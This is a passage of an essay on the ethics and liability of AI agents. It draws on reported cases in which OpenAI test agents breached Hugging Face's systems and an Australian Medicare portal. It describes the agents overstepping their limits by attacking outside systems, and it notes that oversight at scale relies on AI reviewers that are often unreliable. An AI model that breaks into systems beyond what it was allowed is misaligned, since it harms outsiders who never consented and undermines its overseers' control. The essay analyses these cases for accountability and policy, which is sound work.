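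In the Medicare case, nobody seems to have been watching. OpenAI found the breach about eight weeks later in a review of billions of runs. No staff could have read them all, but OpenAI chose how many agents to run and which ones could use the internet.

### Risks that outsiders never accepted

Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests and training. Their lack of consent is a natural ground for complaint but not a sufficient one, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Simpson and Müller's example of the dam suggests that it is fairer to ask whether the people exposed to a new danger are still better off overall and whether the danger is as small as reasonably possible.

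OpenAI has a respectable case on the first point. It tests models for hacking ability so that it can design safeguards before releasing them, and companies like Hugging Face benefit from those safeguards. Its case fails on the second point, because Hugging Face could have benefited equally from a better-isolated test. OpenAI has since introduced two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work and begun requiring agents to run in more secure environments. The Medicare agent was researching public spending, and it is hard to see what Australians gained from letting it do so without the usual safeguards.

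Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since criminals can use agents too, but it does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because an organisation with weak security has not consented to an intrusion.

### Instructions given before the agent acts

If nobody can approve each of an agent's actions, the people who use it have to do more beforehand. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for a woman who leads a research group. There is a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a scheduling conflict or a late request. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, whom she has a duty to supervise. If she had to approve every refusal, she might as well write the replies herself. A weekly total would show the pattern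 only after the students had gone without help.

She should therefore write an agenda before the agent starts, setting out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter (such as her duty to her students), and when it must stop and refer a matter to her. Afterwards she checks what the agent did against the agenda and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues regard this as part of her duty to protect others from harm. They think she should postpone using an agent if the available technology cannot make it follow an agenda or cannot let her check whether it did.

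OpenAI's later experiments offer some support for this. When the company gave the agents the software and instructions it normally supplies to customers, which encourage them to stay within bounds, their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. Even a very low rate may be too high with so many agents, since 1 per cent of the 700 attackers would still be seven.

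The agents' speed is a greater difficulty. From the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, they exchanged an average of about nine messages and files a minute, day and night. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In that time, the agents would have exchanged about 270 more. An agenda could include a rule that stopped them automatically, which would be much quicker. But it must also bind the people who receive the alarm, because the alarm on 27 June worked and they let the test go on.

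Checking what agents did afterwards is no easier. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Shortly before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review past runs, with help from its models. Anyone who oversees a large number of agents therefore has to delegate the oversight as well, and needs to test the machines that do it.

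Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person who oversees one or more agents. They exclude agents that negotiate with each other and institutions that delegate, so their account does not cover the Hugging Face attack, which involved both. It fits the Medicare case better because only one agent was involved, although the delegator, OpenAI, was again an institution.

### Liability without fault

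Suppose OpenAI had given careful instructions, watched every run and responded to every alert, and an agent had still broken into the portal. Baum and colleagues hold that a delegator remains answerable in such a case, a view that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, had developed earlier. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it, which they lack when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that they had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions against harms of that type. On his view, the delegator therefore owes the victim an explanation, though she may have a complete excuse.

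This seems right, and it would burden a company little if it has done nothing wrong. But Baum and colleagues give the people whose interests are at stake the power to demand an explanation, and Services Australia could not use that power while it knew nothing of the breach. A duty to answer therefore has to include a duty to tell the victim that a breach has occurred.

Deciding who is answerable for a harm does not determine who must pay for it. Under the traditional common law, a man who keeps a dangerous animal such as a tiger must compensate anyone it injures, however well he built the cage. A dog's owner is liable without fault only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous, often because it had already bitten someone. The tiger's keeper can be liable without being a bad person, because he chose to keep an animal that everyone knows is dangerous and the neighbours who bear the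 risk had no say.

An agent that sorts email is more like the dog. The model behind most of the July attack was closer to the tiger, because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and was testing its hacking ability with safeguards removed. Under that rule, OpenAI should pay for the damage at Hugging Face even if its supervision was faultless. The Medicare agent is a harder case, because OpenAI had given it an ordinary research task and may not yet have known that such an agent was dangerous. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That is a reason to blame OpenAI less, but it doesn't affect who should pay for the repairs.

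Under strict liability, a company must pay for every breach it reports, so it has a reason to keep quiet, and outsiders may never find out. The Australian government's plans partly allow for this. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, and it intends to introduce a law in 2027 that would make AI companies report such incidents within a set time. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The law would also create a regulator able to impose "significant penalties", as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports.

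The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. As Edison describes it, the offence would apply to developers that had not taken reasonable precautions, so it would punish negligence rather than impose strict liability. That is a reasonable limit for a criminal law, but it leaves open whether a careful developer should compensate its victims.

HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the Medicare breach, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described as minor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government published the review's recommendations on what AI companies should disclose in future but withheld its findings about the breach.
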